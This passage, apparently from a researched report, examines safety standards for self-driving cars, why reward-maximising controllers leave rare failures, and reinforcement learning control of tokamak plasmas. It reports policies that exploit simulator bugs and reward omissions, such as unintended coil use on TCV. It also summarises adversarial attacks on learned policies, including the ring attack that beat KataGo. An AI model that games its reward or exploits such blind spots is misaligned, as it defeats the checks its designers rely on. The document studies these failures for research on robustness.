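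These rates cover every kind of road, vehicle and driver. A robotaxi that works only on city streets should be compared with human driving on the same streets, where the rate may be higher or lower than the national one. The rates also include drunk, speeding and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver is a considerably stricter standard than the average one. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) attributes 28 percent of deaths to alcohol, 26 percent to speed and 9 percent to distraction, categories that can overlap. Removing only the alcohol-related deaths would lower the 2026 rate to about 0.73 per 100 million miles, if drunk drivers account for few of the miles.

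### More situations than anyone can list

These rates are harder to meet because roads vary. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, includes a draft list of what such a vehicle must do: obey temporary restrictions at road works, adapt to the weather, follow instructions from emergency crews and take particular care around children and disabled people. Members of the public and companies that answered an earlier call for evidence said a good driver also understands hand signals.

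Each item is manageable by itself, but they occur together. Suppose ten features of a scene, such as the weather, the light and the road layout, can each take five forms. They combine into almost 10 million scenes, not counting differences in the position, speed or timing of road users. A police officer waving traffic through a red light is already unusual, and training may never have included one at night, in heavy rain, beside road works that have shifted the lanes.

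A longer list doesn't help with situations that nobody thought to include. Autonomous Vehicle International mentions robotaxis that drove into wet concrete and others that dragged emergency-scene tape down the road. Most people have never practised driving near wet concrete, but they know what it is and avoid it. A learned controller has such knowledge only if its training provided it in a form the controller can use when driving.

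The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, points out that states and localities write their own traffic laws, which often require judgement. It considers separate software for every jurisdiction unworkable.

Other road users also respond to the car. One respondent to the UK call for evidence warned that an overly cautious car may provoke more aggressive driving by others. Pedestrians who learn that a certain kind of car always yields may step out in front of it more readily. Recordings of human traffic can't fully show these reactions, because the people in them were responding to human drivers. Deploying a new policy can therefore cause a distribution shift, and a larger fleet may change people's habits further.

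### Safer than the average driver

Companies usually compare their cars with ordinary drivers. Northeastern University's *Navigating the Risks of Self Driving Tech* quotes the robotaxi company Waymo, which reports 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than "an average human driver" over the same distance in its cities. The comparison rests on a standard engineers call positive risk balance, which requires an automated car to present no more risk than a human-driven one. Koopman and Widen trace an influential early version of this standard to a German government ethics commission in 2017. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* defends the comparison by arguing that the alternative to an imperfect robotaxi is a human driver who may be drunk, asleep or texting.

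Koopman objects that the standard doesn't specify which human. An automated car could be safer than an average that includes drunk drivers and still be less safe than a sober driver. Supporters can reply that drunk and distracted people are already driving, and that more people will die while we wait for a better car. If cars 20 percent safer than average had done all the driving in the United States in 2025, about 7,300 fewer people would have died. This reply is persuasive where an automated car replaces a typical mix of drivers, but less so where it replaces a professional taxi driver.

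It also leaves a second problem unsolved, because total deaths can fall while some people become less safe. Imagine that human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Deaths would fall by 30 percent, but twice as many pedestrians would die. Koopman and Widen therefore want developers to limit the transfer of risk to vulnerable people, as well as the total risk. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that net statistics are too abstract and that companies must deal with particular concentrations of risk. The robotaxi company Cruise had to shut down operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although the company claimed, based on its data, a large safety advantage over human drivers.

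For a learned controller, the average standard is the most lenient of the common proposals. A policy can meet it despite driving dangerously near fire engines, if it drives very well on ordinary streets and fire engines are rare enough.

### As safe as a careful and competent driver

Rule-makers in the UK and at the United Nations have chosen a higher standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The law already holds people to this standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The UK's draft principles, published in June 2026, keep this standard and exclude impaired and distracted drivers from the comparison.

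The UN rules are similar. Their central principle is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A UN forum approved the rules in June, with support from markets including China, the European Union and the United States (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two legal instruments, a regulation, is still pending. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

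The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, complains that this standard can't be measured because the UN text neither defines the baseline driver nor explains how a company would demonstrate equivalence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a UN working paper that responds by requiring manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the standard. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver, assess the car's behaviour, or combine the two. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

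This answer makes the standard usable but lets the manufacturer decide much of what it requires. A reference driver who reacts in 1 second and never slows down in anticipation is easy to beat. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) uses the case to ask how to measure a self-driving car's safety. If the benchmark is a driver who was already travelling at the car's speed, the comparison covers only how each reacts. A careful driver might also have driven more slowly past the double-parked cars.

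The UK government prefers to test behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and interacting safely with other road users. It rejected a numerical target for now because early deployments will be too small to provide statistically significant evidence. It reasons that a fleet of vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. Inferring safety from behaviour works fairly well for people, because someone who handles a varied driving test sensibly will probably also handle a hand signal that the test left out. The inference is weaker for a learned controller, which may pass the same test but mishandle the hand signal. Unless the controller is robust, we can infer little from its good behaviour in a test about how it will behave in other situations.

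Some respondents to the UK's call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines, which don't get tired or drunk. The government replied that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the international rules would delay the benefits.

### No unreasonable risk in any foreseeable situation

Many safety engineers start from the hazards instead of the human driver. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen write that the car industry usually defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. This definition comes from ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, which counts a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context under society's moral norms. Koopman and Widen go further and require a car to meet several conditions at once, including a positive risk balance, conformity with safety standards and no negligent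 driving. On this view, a car that drives through a crossing full of people is unsafe even if it hits nobody and has a good record elsewhere.

No driver can avoid every collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to a clause in the UN draft under which automated driving "shall not cause collisions", because the clause did not account for stopping distances, blocked sensors and the unpredictable behaviour of others. It asked US regulators to limit the duty to avoiding unreasonable risk. That limit would allow for crashes no controller could prevent, such as when a person steps out 5 metres ahead of a car at 30 miles an hour. Such a crash may be nobody's failure. But carmakers criticise the "careful and competent" standard as hard to measure, and their preferred term, "unreasonable", is no easier to measure.

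According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenarios to check that they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. But a manufacturer may not foresee a hazard such as wet concrete at road works until a car has driven into it. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars in service, so they can use such events to improve later versions, but monitoring can't protect the people involved in the first one. Their safety depends on whether the car behaves acceptably in a situation that the manufacturer's scenarios didn't include.

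### How the car compares with the tokamak

| | Tokamak | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Mainly the owner; the public only if containment also fails | Passengers and people nearby |
| How fast an error grows | Within milliseconds | Within tenths of a second to several seconds |
| How varied the conditions are | One machine governed by largely known physics, with ageing parts and some surprises | Open-ended, with people who react to the car |
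| Whether stopping is safe | Only if the controller can bring the plasma down gradually | Usually, depending on the place |

The first difference most affects how many failures are tolerable. ARC should withstand a mitigated disruption every day. A pedestrian has no comparable protection from a car and, unlike the plant's owner, gains nothing from the risk.

A car's controller has more time to correct an error than a fusion reactor's. At SPARC's planned operating point, an error in the plasma's vertical position nearly triples in 11 milliseconds. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour and pointing 1 degree off course takes over 4 seconds to drift a metre sideways. In an emergency, the time available shrinks to tenths of a second, but that is still long enough for dozens of measurements and for a separate braking system to act.

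A self-driving car's controller faces more varied situations than a tokamak's. The tokamak's controller must respond precisely, but physicists can partly model the plasma's behaviour, and operators decide when to run the machine and with which settings. A car's makers can restrict it to certain streets and weather, but they cannot choose who steps into the road. The car's controller is therefore more likely to fail by misjudging a scene than by losing stability.

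Stopping is a much better fallback for a car than for a fusion reactor, because a stationary car needs no further control to stay where it is, while a hot plasma needs control until shutdown ends. But a car that stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine creates a new danger.

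## Why does training for high average reward leave rare failures?

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and a failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes barely changes that average. A larger penalty for failing helps only if the failure occurs during training. A policy can also fail because the simulator differs from the real plant, because the reward omits something important, or because a tiny change in a measurement leads to very different behaviour.

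### A choice between two policies

Suppose a training algorithm has to choose between two policies. Policy A earns 1 in almost every episode, but once in 10,000 episodes it fails and scores −10. Policy B is more cautious and always earns 0.99. Their averages are

$$J_A = 0.9999 \times 1 + 0.0001 \times (-10) = 0.9989, \qquad J_B = 0.99.$$

Training selects policy A because, over 10,000 episodes, policy B gives up 100 points to avoid a single loss of 11. If the failure is a severe disruption or a death, most people would choose B, but A is still optimal under this reward.

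A larger penalty can reverse the order. B has the higher average once a failure scores below −99, and if it scores −1,000, A's average falls to about 0.90. However, the algorithm doesn't know these averages. It estimates them from the episodes it runs, and the chance that an event of probability $p$ occurs at least once in $n$ episodes is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in 4,000 episodes is about 33 percent. In the other 67 percent of cases, A has a perfect record, and its estimated average is exactly 1 however large the penalty is. If the failure occurs once, the estimate drops to 0.75, which is below A's true average. About 30,000 episodes are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

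An average can also hide a poor trade-off within an episode. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* trained a policy to control two properties of a simulated ITER-scale plasma, its stored energy and its safety factor, which describes how tightly the magnetic field lines twist and affects stability. The reward was the product of a score for each property, and discounting gave earlier rewards more weight. When the energy target changed, the policy corrected the energy quickly but let the safety-factor error grow for a while. In most of the fixed-target runs that failed, the energy was within tolerance but the safety factor was not.

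### Failures that testing misses too

Random testing has the same sampling problem as training. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) describes a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell once in every 110,000 episodes. A tester who picked starting poses at random would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the training took. In a random evaluation of 50 versions of the policy, saved at different stages of training, 36 never fell, so the results could not rank those 36.

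The researchers looked for failures deliberately. Early versions of a policy fall often, so a second network can learn from them which starting poses are dangerous. The researchers then tested the final policy on the poses this network rated worst, and typically found a fall within 33 episodes. The method depends on the final policy failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. Retrying every pose that had caused a fall in training is simpler, but it found no falls for one of the humanoids, which still fell from other poses.

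### The simulation gap

A policy trained in a simulator is, at best, optimal for that simulator. Recht writes that an engineer who fits a model to data and then optimises a policy for that model is solving "the wrong problem", although the policy may work well if the model is close to reality.

Optimisation can make a small modelling error matter more. Take again a plant whose error grows by 20 percent per step, and let training choose the strength $k$ of the correction:

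$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - k\,x_t.$$

If the reward favours small errors, training settles on $k = 1.2$, which removes the whole error in one step. Suppose measurements on the real plant arrive one step late, a delay the simulator left out. With $k = 1.2$, the error swings back and forth and grows by about 10 percent per step. The correction of $k = 0.7$ from the earlier example scores worse in the simulator but tolerates this delay.

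Martin Riedmiller, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the TCV controller, told the podcast TalkRL that the team feared the policy would find a solution that worked only in the simulator, which omitted some physical effects. Signal delays were one problem they had to handle. The team couldn't learn a better model from recorded experiments, because each lasted only one or two seconds and few took place under relevant conditions. Tests on the machine were also scarce. If one failed, the team might get two or three more attempts that day and then have to wait a week.

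Some policies exploit errors in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* describes simulated agents that learned to "surf" on boxes by using bugs in a physics engine. Such behaviour is easy to spot, but an error that matters only near the plant's limits is harder to find because engineers have little data from there and can't safely collect much more.

### What the reward leaves out

Training doesn't discourage harm that the reward doesn't measure. The simplest safety reward for driving is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this scores a near-collision the same as safer driving. A car that passes a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare gets the same reward as one that leaves 2 metres. Near misses are much more common than collisions, so this reward leaves out the most common warning of a rare failure.

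In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared the scores that published reward functions give to a car that stays parked and a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash under each reward function before staying parked would earn more than driving. Suppose a completed trip earns 1, a crash −10 and staying parked 0. Driving then breaks even at ten completed trips per crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 105 kilometres. For all nine reward functions, the break-even crash rate was at least about 2,000 times the rate they estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

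These reward functions come from research papers, including one about a racing game, so they don't show what robotaxi companies use. Researchers also have a reason to keep the penalty low, because an untrained policy crashes constantly and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. But if the penalty is low, a policy can crash and still score well. In the example above, a standard of one crash per million kilometres would require a penalty of about 100,000. A policy that met this standard would crash once in 100,000 trips, so training would rarely include the crashes the penalty is meant to prevent.

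Designers usually find omissions in the reward by watching what the policy does. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy behaved acceptably. Trial and error corrects common faults, but a fault that appears once in 10,000 episodes will probably not appear while anyone is watching.

The TCV policy that strained the machine resulted from such an omission. Riedmiller told TalkRL that the policy kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for another purpose, which an engineer would have avoided for mechanical reasons. The DeepMind team didn't know of the problem, so neither the reward nor the simulation's rules prevented this use of the coils. The physicists in Lausanne were impressed, but they asked the team not to use the coils that way again because they feared that something would eventually break.

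Riedmiller also thought the result was encouraging, because it had given the physicists a new insight. It is less encouraging about reliability, because the policy would have kept its high score until a part failed. Each experiment lasted about two seconds, and the damage would have built up over many of them. Experts found the problem because they recognised that the coils were doing an unusual job.

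### Variation between training runs

Training is partly random because the network's initial weights, the starting states and the exploratory actions all vary, so two policies with similar scores can fail at different rates. Uesato and colleagues evaluated five separate agents on each of their tasks. On a simulated racetrack, the best agent crashed once in about 2,700 episodes and the worst once in 200. On the humanoid task, the agents' failure rates ranged from one fall in 180,000 episodes to one in 60,000. A developer who retrains a policy can't assume that its failure rate will stay the same, even if nothing else has changed.

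Different training methods can also produce policies that score similarly but fail at different levels of disturbance. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compares policies trained with several methods to balance a pole on a moving cart. Four of the methods did about equally well without disturbances. Random noise in the forces on the pole made performance decline steadily. Under a sudden, lasting change, the score held up until the policy could no longer balance the pole, and then collapsed. One policy tolerated a constant force of up to about 5 newtons added to its commands, while the others failed at smaller forces. Two of the four methods were designed for robustness, but they had no clear advantage.

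Under large disturbances, one method scored misleadingly well, slightly above the rest, because it failed so quickly that its average covered fewer steps. Glossop's test used a single simple plant and 25 runs per setting, so it is weak evidence of which method is best. But as in Stein's X-29 simulations, results under mild disturbances were little help in predicting where control would fail.

### When tiny changes have large effects

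Neural networks can respond strongly to input changes that look insignificant. In 2017, Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this to degrade trained reinforcement learning policies. At every step, they applied a known attack on image classifiers, which calculates how the network's output depends on each input and then shifts every input slightly in the most harmful direction. Kos and Song found that the attack still works if the attacker disturbs only some observations, for example when the policy expects a high reward. Lin and colleagues limited their attack to moments when the best action was much better than the worst.

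Later work found that harm can follow from a single tiny change with no attacker involved. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated control tasks with no randomness. They started two runs of the same policy from almost the same state and measured how fast the distance $\delta_t$ between them grew. The long-run growth rate is called the maximal Lyapunov exponent:

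$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_0}.$$

If $\lambda_1$ is negative, the two runs converge, and the controller corrects the disturbance. If $\lambda_1$ is positive, the runs separate exponentially. If they separate but remain within a bounded region, the system is chaotic, and the controlled machine's exact path becomes unpredictable.

In one example, a two-legged walker started with its torso tilted by an extra 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps, its movements clearly differed from those of the undisturbed walker, and its total reward differed substantially. An error that grows 15 percent per step is enough to cause this, since it would grow from 0.0005 degrees to half a degree in 50 steps.

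Young and Pugeault tested policies from three training algorithms on seven tasks. On the four complex tasks, which involved walking, running or standing, all three algorithms produced chaotic behaviour. On the three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, two algorithms produced stable behaviour and the third produced mildly chaotic behaviour. Without a controller, small disturbances neither grew nor shrank in any of the tasks, so the chaos came from the policies' actions.

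Chaos can also help explain why training runs differ. Young and Pugeault cite a proof that the expected return can become a fractal function of the policy's parameters once $\lambda_1$ exceeds $-\ln\gamma$. For a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold corresponds to small differences in state growing by about 1 percent per step. Above it, a very small update to the network may change the score sharply.

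Chaotic motion isn't always a failure, because a walker that takes slightly different steps may still reach its destination. Holding a plasma in a fixed position is also more like the simple tasks than like walking, and the study included neither plasmas nor cars. But when a controlled system is chaotic, a successful test from one starting state is only weak evidence that the system will succeed from a very similar one, and sensors are rarely accurate to 0.0005 degrees.

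### Go programs and their blind spot

A policy also influences its own training data, because its actions determine which states it visits. As a driving policy gets better at staying in its lane, it gets less practice at recovering from the edge of the road. If a gust of wind then pushes the car there, the policy is in a state that became rare in training as its driving improved, so training itself has produced a distribution shift.

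The board game Go shows how much such training can miss. The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves, so they train mainly against opponents that play the way they do. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time, by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

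The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games too soon, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the protected program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without look-ahead. It also won about 96 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent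 until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. People have since used the trick to beat several other leading programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

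### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the updated program, and it won 47 percent of games with a slightly different version of the attack.

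Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

| Defence | Result against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|
| Adding attack positions to KataGo's training | The May 2024 version lost 56% of games while examining 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and KataGo | The final version lost 42% at 65,536 positions per move and 81% at 512 |
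| Replacing the network with a different type, a vision transformer | The new program lost 78% at 65,536 positions per move |

The nine rounds of training gave some protection. The adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move won only 4 percent at 4,096. But it had used less than 5 percent of the defended program's computing power, and it had found yet another version of the ring attack. Human players see only slight differences between the versions and find them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had learned to recognise the examples in its training but not the general idea behind the attack.

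The third defence used a different type of network but had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training process is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging groups of stones that works in its own games but fails badly on rings. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes relatively little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. In their experiments, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them.

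### What an adversary shows about natural disturbances

A successful attack proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often it would occur without an attacker. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years because ordinary opponents had no reason to steer the game towards it. The Go results also show that a system can perform excellently on average and still make a gross error, and that fixing the known examples may leave the underlying weakness in place.

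Deliberate noise is also much more harmful than random noise of the same size. Suppose a network's output depends equally on 100 sensor readings, and each reading is off by a small amount $\varepsilon$. An attacker chooses the directions of the errors so that they all add up, which changes the output in proportion to $100\varepsilon$. Independent random errors mostly cancel, so their typical total is only $10\varepsilon$. The chance that all 100 random errors match the attacker's choices is less than one in $10^{30}$.

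Natural errors aren't always independent, though. A wrong calibration or a faulty power supply can shift many readings at once, and by more than an attacker's $\varepsilon$, so a policy that withstands small deliberate changes may still fail when a sensor breaks.

Attacks also deserve more weight for self-driving cars than for fusion reactors. Some people on the road might deliberately exploit a controller's weaknesses, for instance by stepping out in front of a car that they know will stop, whereas disturbances in a plasma aren't chosen to make the controller fail. A large fleet can also run into rare failures without any attacker. At 100,000 trips a day, a situation that occurs once in a million trips will occur about every ten days.

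Uesato and colleagues found a way to connect deliberate searches with natural failure rates. Their tester chose only among starting conditions that could occur anyway, but chose the dangerous ones more often. If a condition $x$ has natural probability $p(x)$ and the tester picks it with probability $q(x)$, the failure rate over $n$ tests is estimated as

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t,$$

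where $c_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure in a condition that the tester picks 1,000 times too often thus counts as a thousandth of a failure. To estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, this method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing about 510,000. It works only if the tester knows how common each condition is. The designer of a simulator knows this for the simulator, but nobody has a complete list of what happens on roads, let alone the frequencies.

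### Current benchmarks

Researchers now test robustness against more kinds of disturbance than in the early attacks, which targeted observations. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) is a collection of simulated tasks that lets them disturb what the policy observes, what it does, the reward it receives and the physics of its surroundings. It classes random disturbances as easy and those chosen by an adversary as hard.

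*RobustVLA* (2025) applies similar tests to models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It disturbs the images in five ways, such as rotating them or covering parts of them, and the robot's actions in three. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, also varies gravity, the friction between fingertips and keys, and the starting position of the hands. Researchers can combine these disturbances and set the strength and frequency of each. Testing combinations matters because a policy may cope with a noisy sensor or a slippery surface alone but fail when both occur together.

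These benchmarks can show how much of each known kind of disturbance different policies tolerate, but they are less suited to finding rare failures. *RobustVLA*, for example, compares models by their average success rate under each disturbance, and a rare failure barely changes an average. If a benchmark ran 500 episodes per setting, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would have a 95 percent chance of not appearing in a given setting.

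## How have reinforcement learning controllers performed in unfamiliar tokamak conditions?

Reinforcement learning has controlled real plasmas on at least five tokamaks, in some cases with more heating than in training or with many sensors missing. In the published experiments, the controllers usually kept control of the plasma in unfamiliar conditions, though less accurately. These tests lasted only seconds, and most of the evidence about larger changes in conditions comes from simulations.

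### The first experiments

Degrave and colleagues first demonstrated a reinforcement learning controller on the TCV tokamak in 2022. They trained policies in a physics simulator to control the plasma's position, current and shape, with a reward for matching the target, and then ran them on the machine. The policies produced ordinary elongated plasmas, several unusual shapes, and two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. The experiments showed that a policy trained only in simulation can work on a real tokamak, but they provided less evidence about unplanned conditions. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* that earlier learned controllers aimed at fixed targets or planned sequences and assumed that every sensor worked.

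The first policies were also less accurate than conventional controllers in some respects. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues changed the network and the training procedure. In simulation, these changes improved shape accuracy by up to 65 percent, which would reduce a 2-centimetre error to 0.7 centimetres. They also greatly reduced a lasting error in the plasma current and made training for a new task at least three times as fast.

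*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested reinforcement learning on a different task, avoiding tearing instabilities in the DIII-D tokamak. In a tearing instability, the plasma's nested magnetic surfaces break and reconnect, which lets heat escape and can lead to a disruption. The researchers first trained a neural network on past discharges to predict the risk of an instability. They then trained a policy to keep the plasma's pressure high while the predicted risk stayed below a threshold. On DIII-D, the policy adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape, and it kept the predicted risk below the threshold even in conditions that favour the instability. However, keeping the predicted risk low protects the plasma only if the network's predictions are accurate in those conditions.

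### More heating than in training

Later experiments on DIII-D tested a policy outside its training conditions more directly. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used one neural network to replace both the program that normally works out the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements and the PID formulas that then correct the boundary. The network read the sensors directly and sent commands to 18 coils every 250 microseconds.

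Each training episode started from a recorded plasma state that the researchers altered at random, a practice called domain randomisation. They varied the temperature at the plasma's centre from about 12 to 58 million degrees Celsius, varied the amount of impurities, shifted the starting coil currents by up to 100 amperes, and added noise to the measurements. In their view, the controller is robust within these ranges and may still work outside them, but less precisely.

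The simulator used to train the first set of policies left out the beams of fast atoms that heat DIII-D's plasma. Episodes could start with a hot plasma, but it then cooled, so the policies never practiced controlling a plasma that stayed hot. Episodes also lasted at most one second.

In the first test, a policy controlled the plasma for half a second while a conventional controller helped with fast vertical movements. The researchers then extended the test to 3 seconds, with more heating than in the reference discharge used for training. The policy held the centre of the plasma on target, even after they switched off the conventional controller. But the plasma's outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. The extra heating had raised the plasma's pressure, and the policy produced 15 percent less total coil current, so the plasma expanded.

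Another policy was trained on a discharge with only short bursts of 2 megawatts of beam heating. It then ran on the machine with a continuous 7.5 megawatts and a plasma in H-mode, a state in which the plasma holds its heat much better. It kept control, but its errors were larger until the beams switched off. In the first set of policies, errors in the plasma's shape and position generally grew with the plasma's pressure.

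The researchers then trained a second set of policies using measured temperature and density profiles, which they multiplied by a random factor of up to 4 and held constant during each episode. These policies kept the overall shape error within 1.5 centimetres and the centre within 1 centimetre. Changes in beam power and injections of frozen fuel pellets did not visibly move the plasma's centre.

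The error in the X-point's vertical position remained large. The X-point is where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, and it helps determine where escaping heat reaches the wall. Across 11 discharges, its typical position error was about 4 centimetres vertically, compared with 0.4 centimetres horizontally. Subbotin and colleagues explain that the X-point depends on how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, and they had not controlled that distribution in training.

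The improvement in the second set shows that retraining can correct a known weakness, but the greater variety of starting states may have helped as much as the new treatment of heating. The new policies trained on 2,230 starting states from 14 discharges, compared with 119 from 5 discharges for the policy whose plasma approached the wall. The error statistics for the 11 discharges cover only the last 100 milliseconds under each policy, or 1.1 seconds in total.

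### Missing sensors

Sensors on a tokamak often fail. During DIII-D experiments by Sorokin and colleagues, 33 of the 114 magnetic sensors that their policy could use were unavailable. The researchers had prepared for this by switching off each sensor with 30 percent probability at the start of every training episode. The policy received no list of missing sensors and had to rely on the remaining ones.

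They compared several versions in simulation, using the set of sensors that was missing on the real machine:

| Training | Average boundary error |
|---|---|
| 10% of sensors off, chosen at random | 5.4 cm |
| 30% off, chosen at random | 4.1 cm |
| 50% off, chosen at random | 3.9 cm |
| Exactly the real set off | 3.4 cm |

The version trained with 50 percent missing had a better average than the one trained with 30 percent. But for some of the 120 target shapes, it lost the X-point and the plasma came to rest against the wall, so the researchers chose the 30 percent version.

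An average also hid failures in another of their comparisons. During training, the network normally had a second task, estimating how far the boundary was from its target. When the researchers removed this task, the average reward stayed at about 0.41, but episode length varied much more. They interpret this as a sign that episodes often ended early after the boundary strayed too far.

On DIII-D, the policy followed a moving X-point in one discharge and held a fixed shape in another. In the second discharge, the X-point was off by 6.9 centimetres, compared with 2.8 and 1.0 centimetres in two simulators. A constant offset in DIII-D's magnetic readings may explain the larger error. Engineers have calibrated the conventional boundary calculation to compensate for such an offset, but the policy read the raw signals, so its inputs would have differed from those in training. The plasma kept its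 intended type of shape throughout.

The conventional controller was more accurate than the policy where the researchers compared the two. In simulation, its average boundary error for the fixed shape was 1.9 centimetres, against 4.5 for the policy. The researchers had expected this because engineers had tuned the conventional controller for that operating point. The researchers see the policy's advantage as its tolerance of missing sensors.

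The training covered independent failures better than shared ones. Gupta examined 300 discharges from MAST, a British tokamak that operated until 2013. In every discharge, the instrument measuring the plasma's density and the one measuring its light were missing exactly the same share of data as each other, because one trigger started both. Similarly, if ten magnetic sensors shared a power supply, one fault could disable them all. But if each sensor fails independently in training with a probability of 30 percent, all ten are missing in only about 1 episode in 170,000. A million training steps, as in the DIII-D work, amount to 1,000 full-length episodes, so the policy would almost certainly never train without that group.

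Gupta also tested how missing data affect prediction models, using TokaMark, a set of prediction tasks based on MAST data. A control system may use such predictions to decide when to intervene, though the models don't control the plasma themselves. Each model received 150 milliseconds of measurements and had to predict the plasma current 100 milliseconds later. One was an LSTM, a neural network that reads measurements in chronological order. Its error was unaffected when the first 60 percent of the data was missing, but more than tripled when the last 20 percent was missing.

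The same network could raise an alarm when it predicted a fall in the current. With complete data, it warned of 26 of 50 disruptions. When the last quarter of the data was missing and replaced with zeros, it warned of none. Using average values instead of zeros raised the number to 50, but this result is hard to interpret because every test discharge ended in a disruption, so a model that always raised an alarm would have scored the same. Even with complete data, the average warning time was only 12 to 15 milliseconds, while a controlled shutdown of a large tokamak needs 50 to 100 milliseconds.

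### Disturbances and a falling current

Researchers have also run experiments on three tokamaks in China. The first, EAST, has superconducting coils and can sustain a plasma for much longer than DIII-D. Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied its response to sudden disturbances in *Isoflux plasma shape control under large transient disturbances on EAST via reinforcement learning*. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists this study among the demonstrations of learned magnetic control.

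Haoyu Wang, from the institute that runs EAST, presented related work at a conference in October 2025. *Reinforcement Learning Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux scheme on superconductor tokamak* reports simulations and experiments in which a learned controller followed the target shape more accurately than PID. Under magnetic disturbances, the controller kept the boundary's magnetic flux within 0.001 webers of its target and its field within 0.0002 teslas. It used past measurements as well as current ones because currents in the machine's double-walled vessel delay the plasma's response. This is good evidence that the controller tolerates one kind of disturbance, but it doesn't show how the controller would handle a faulty sensor or a different plasma.

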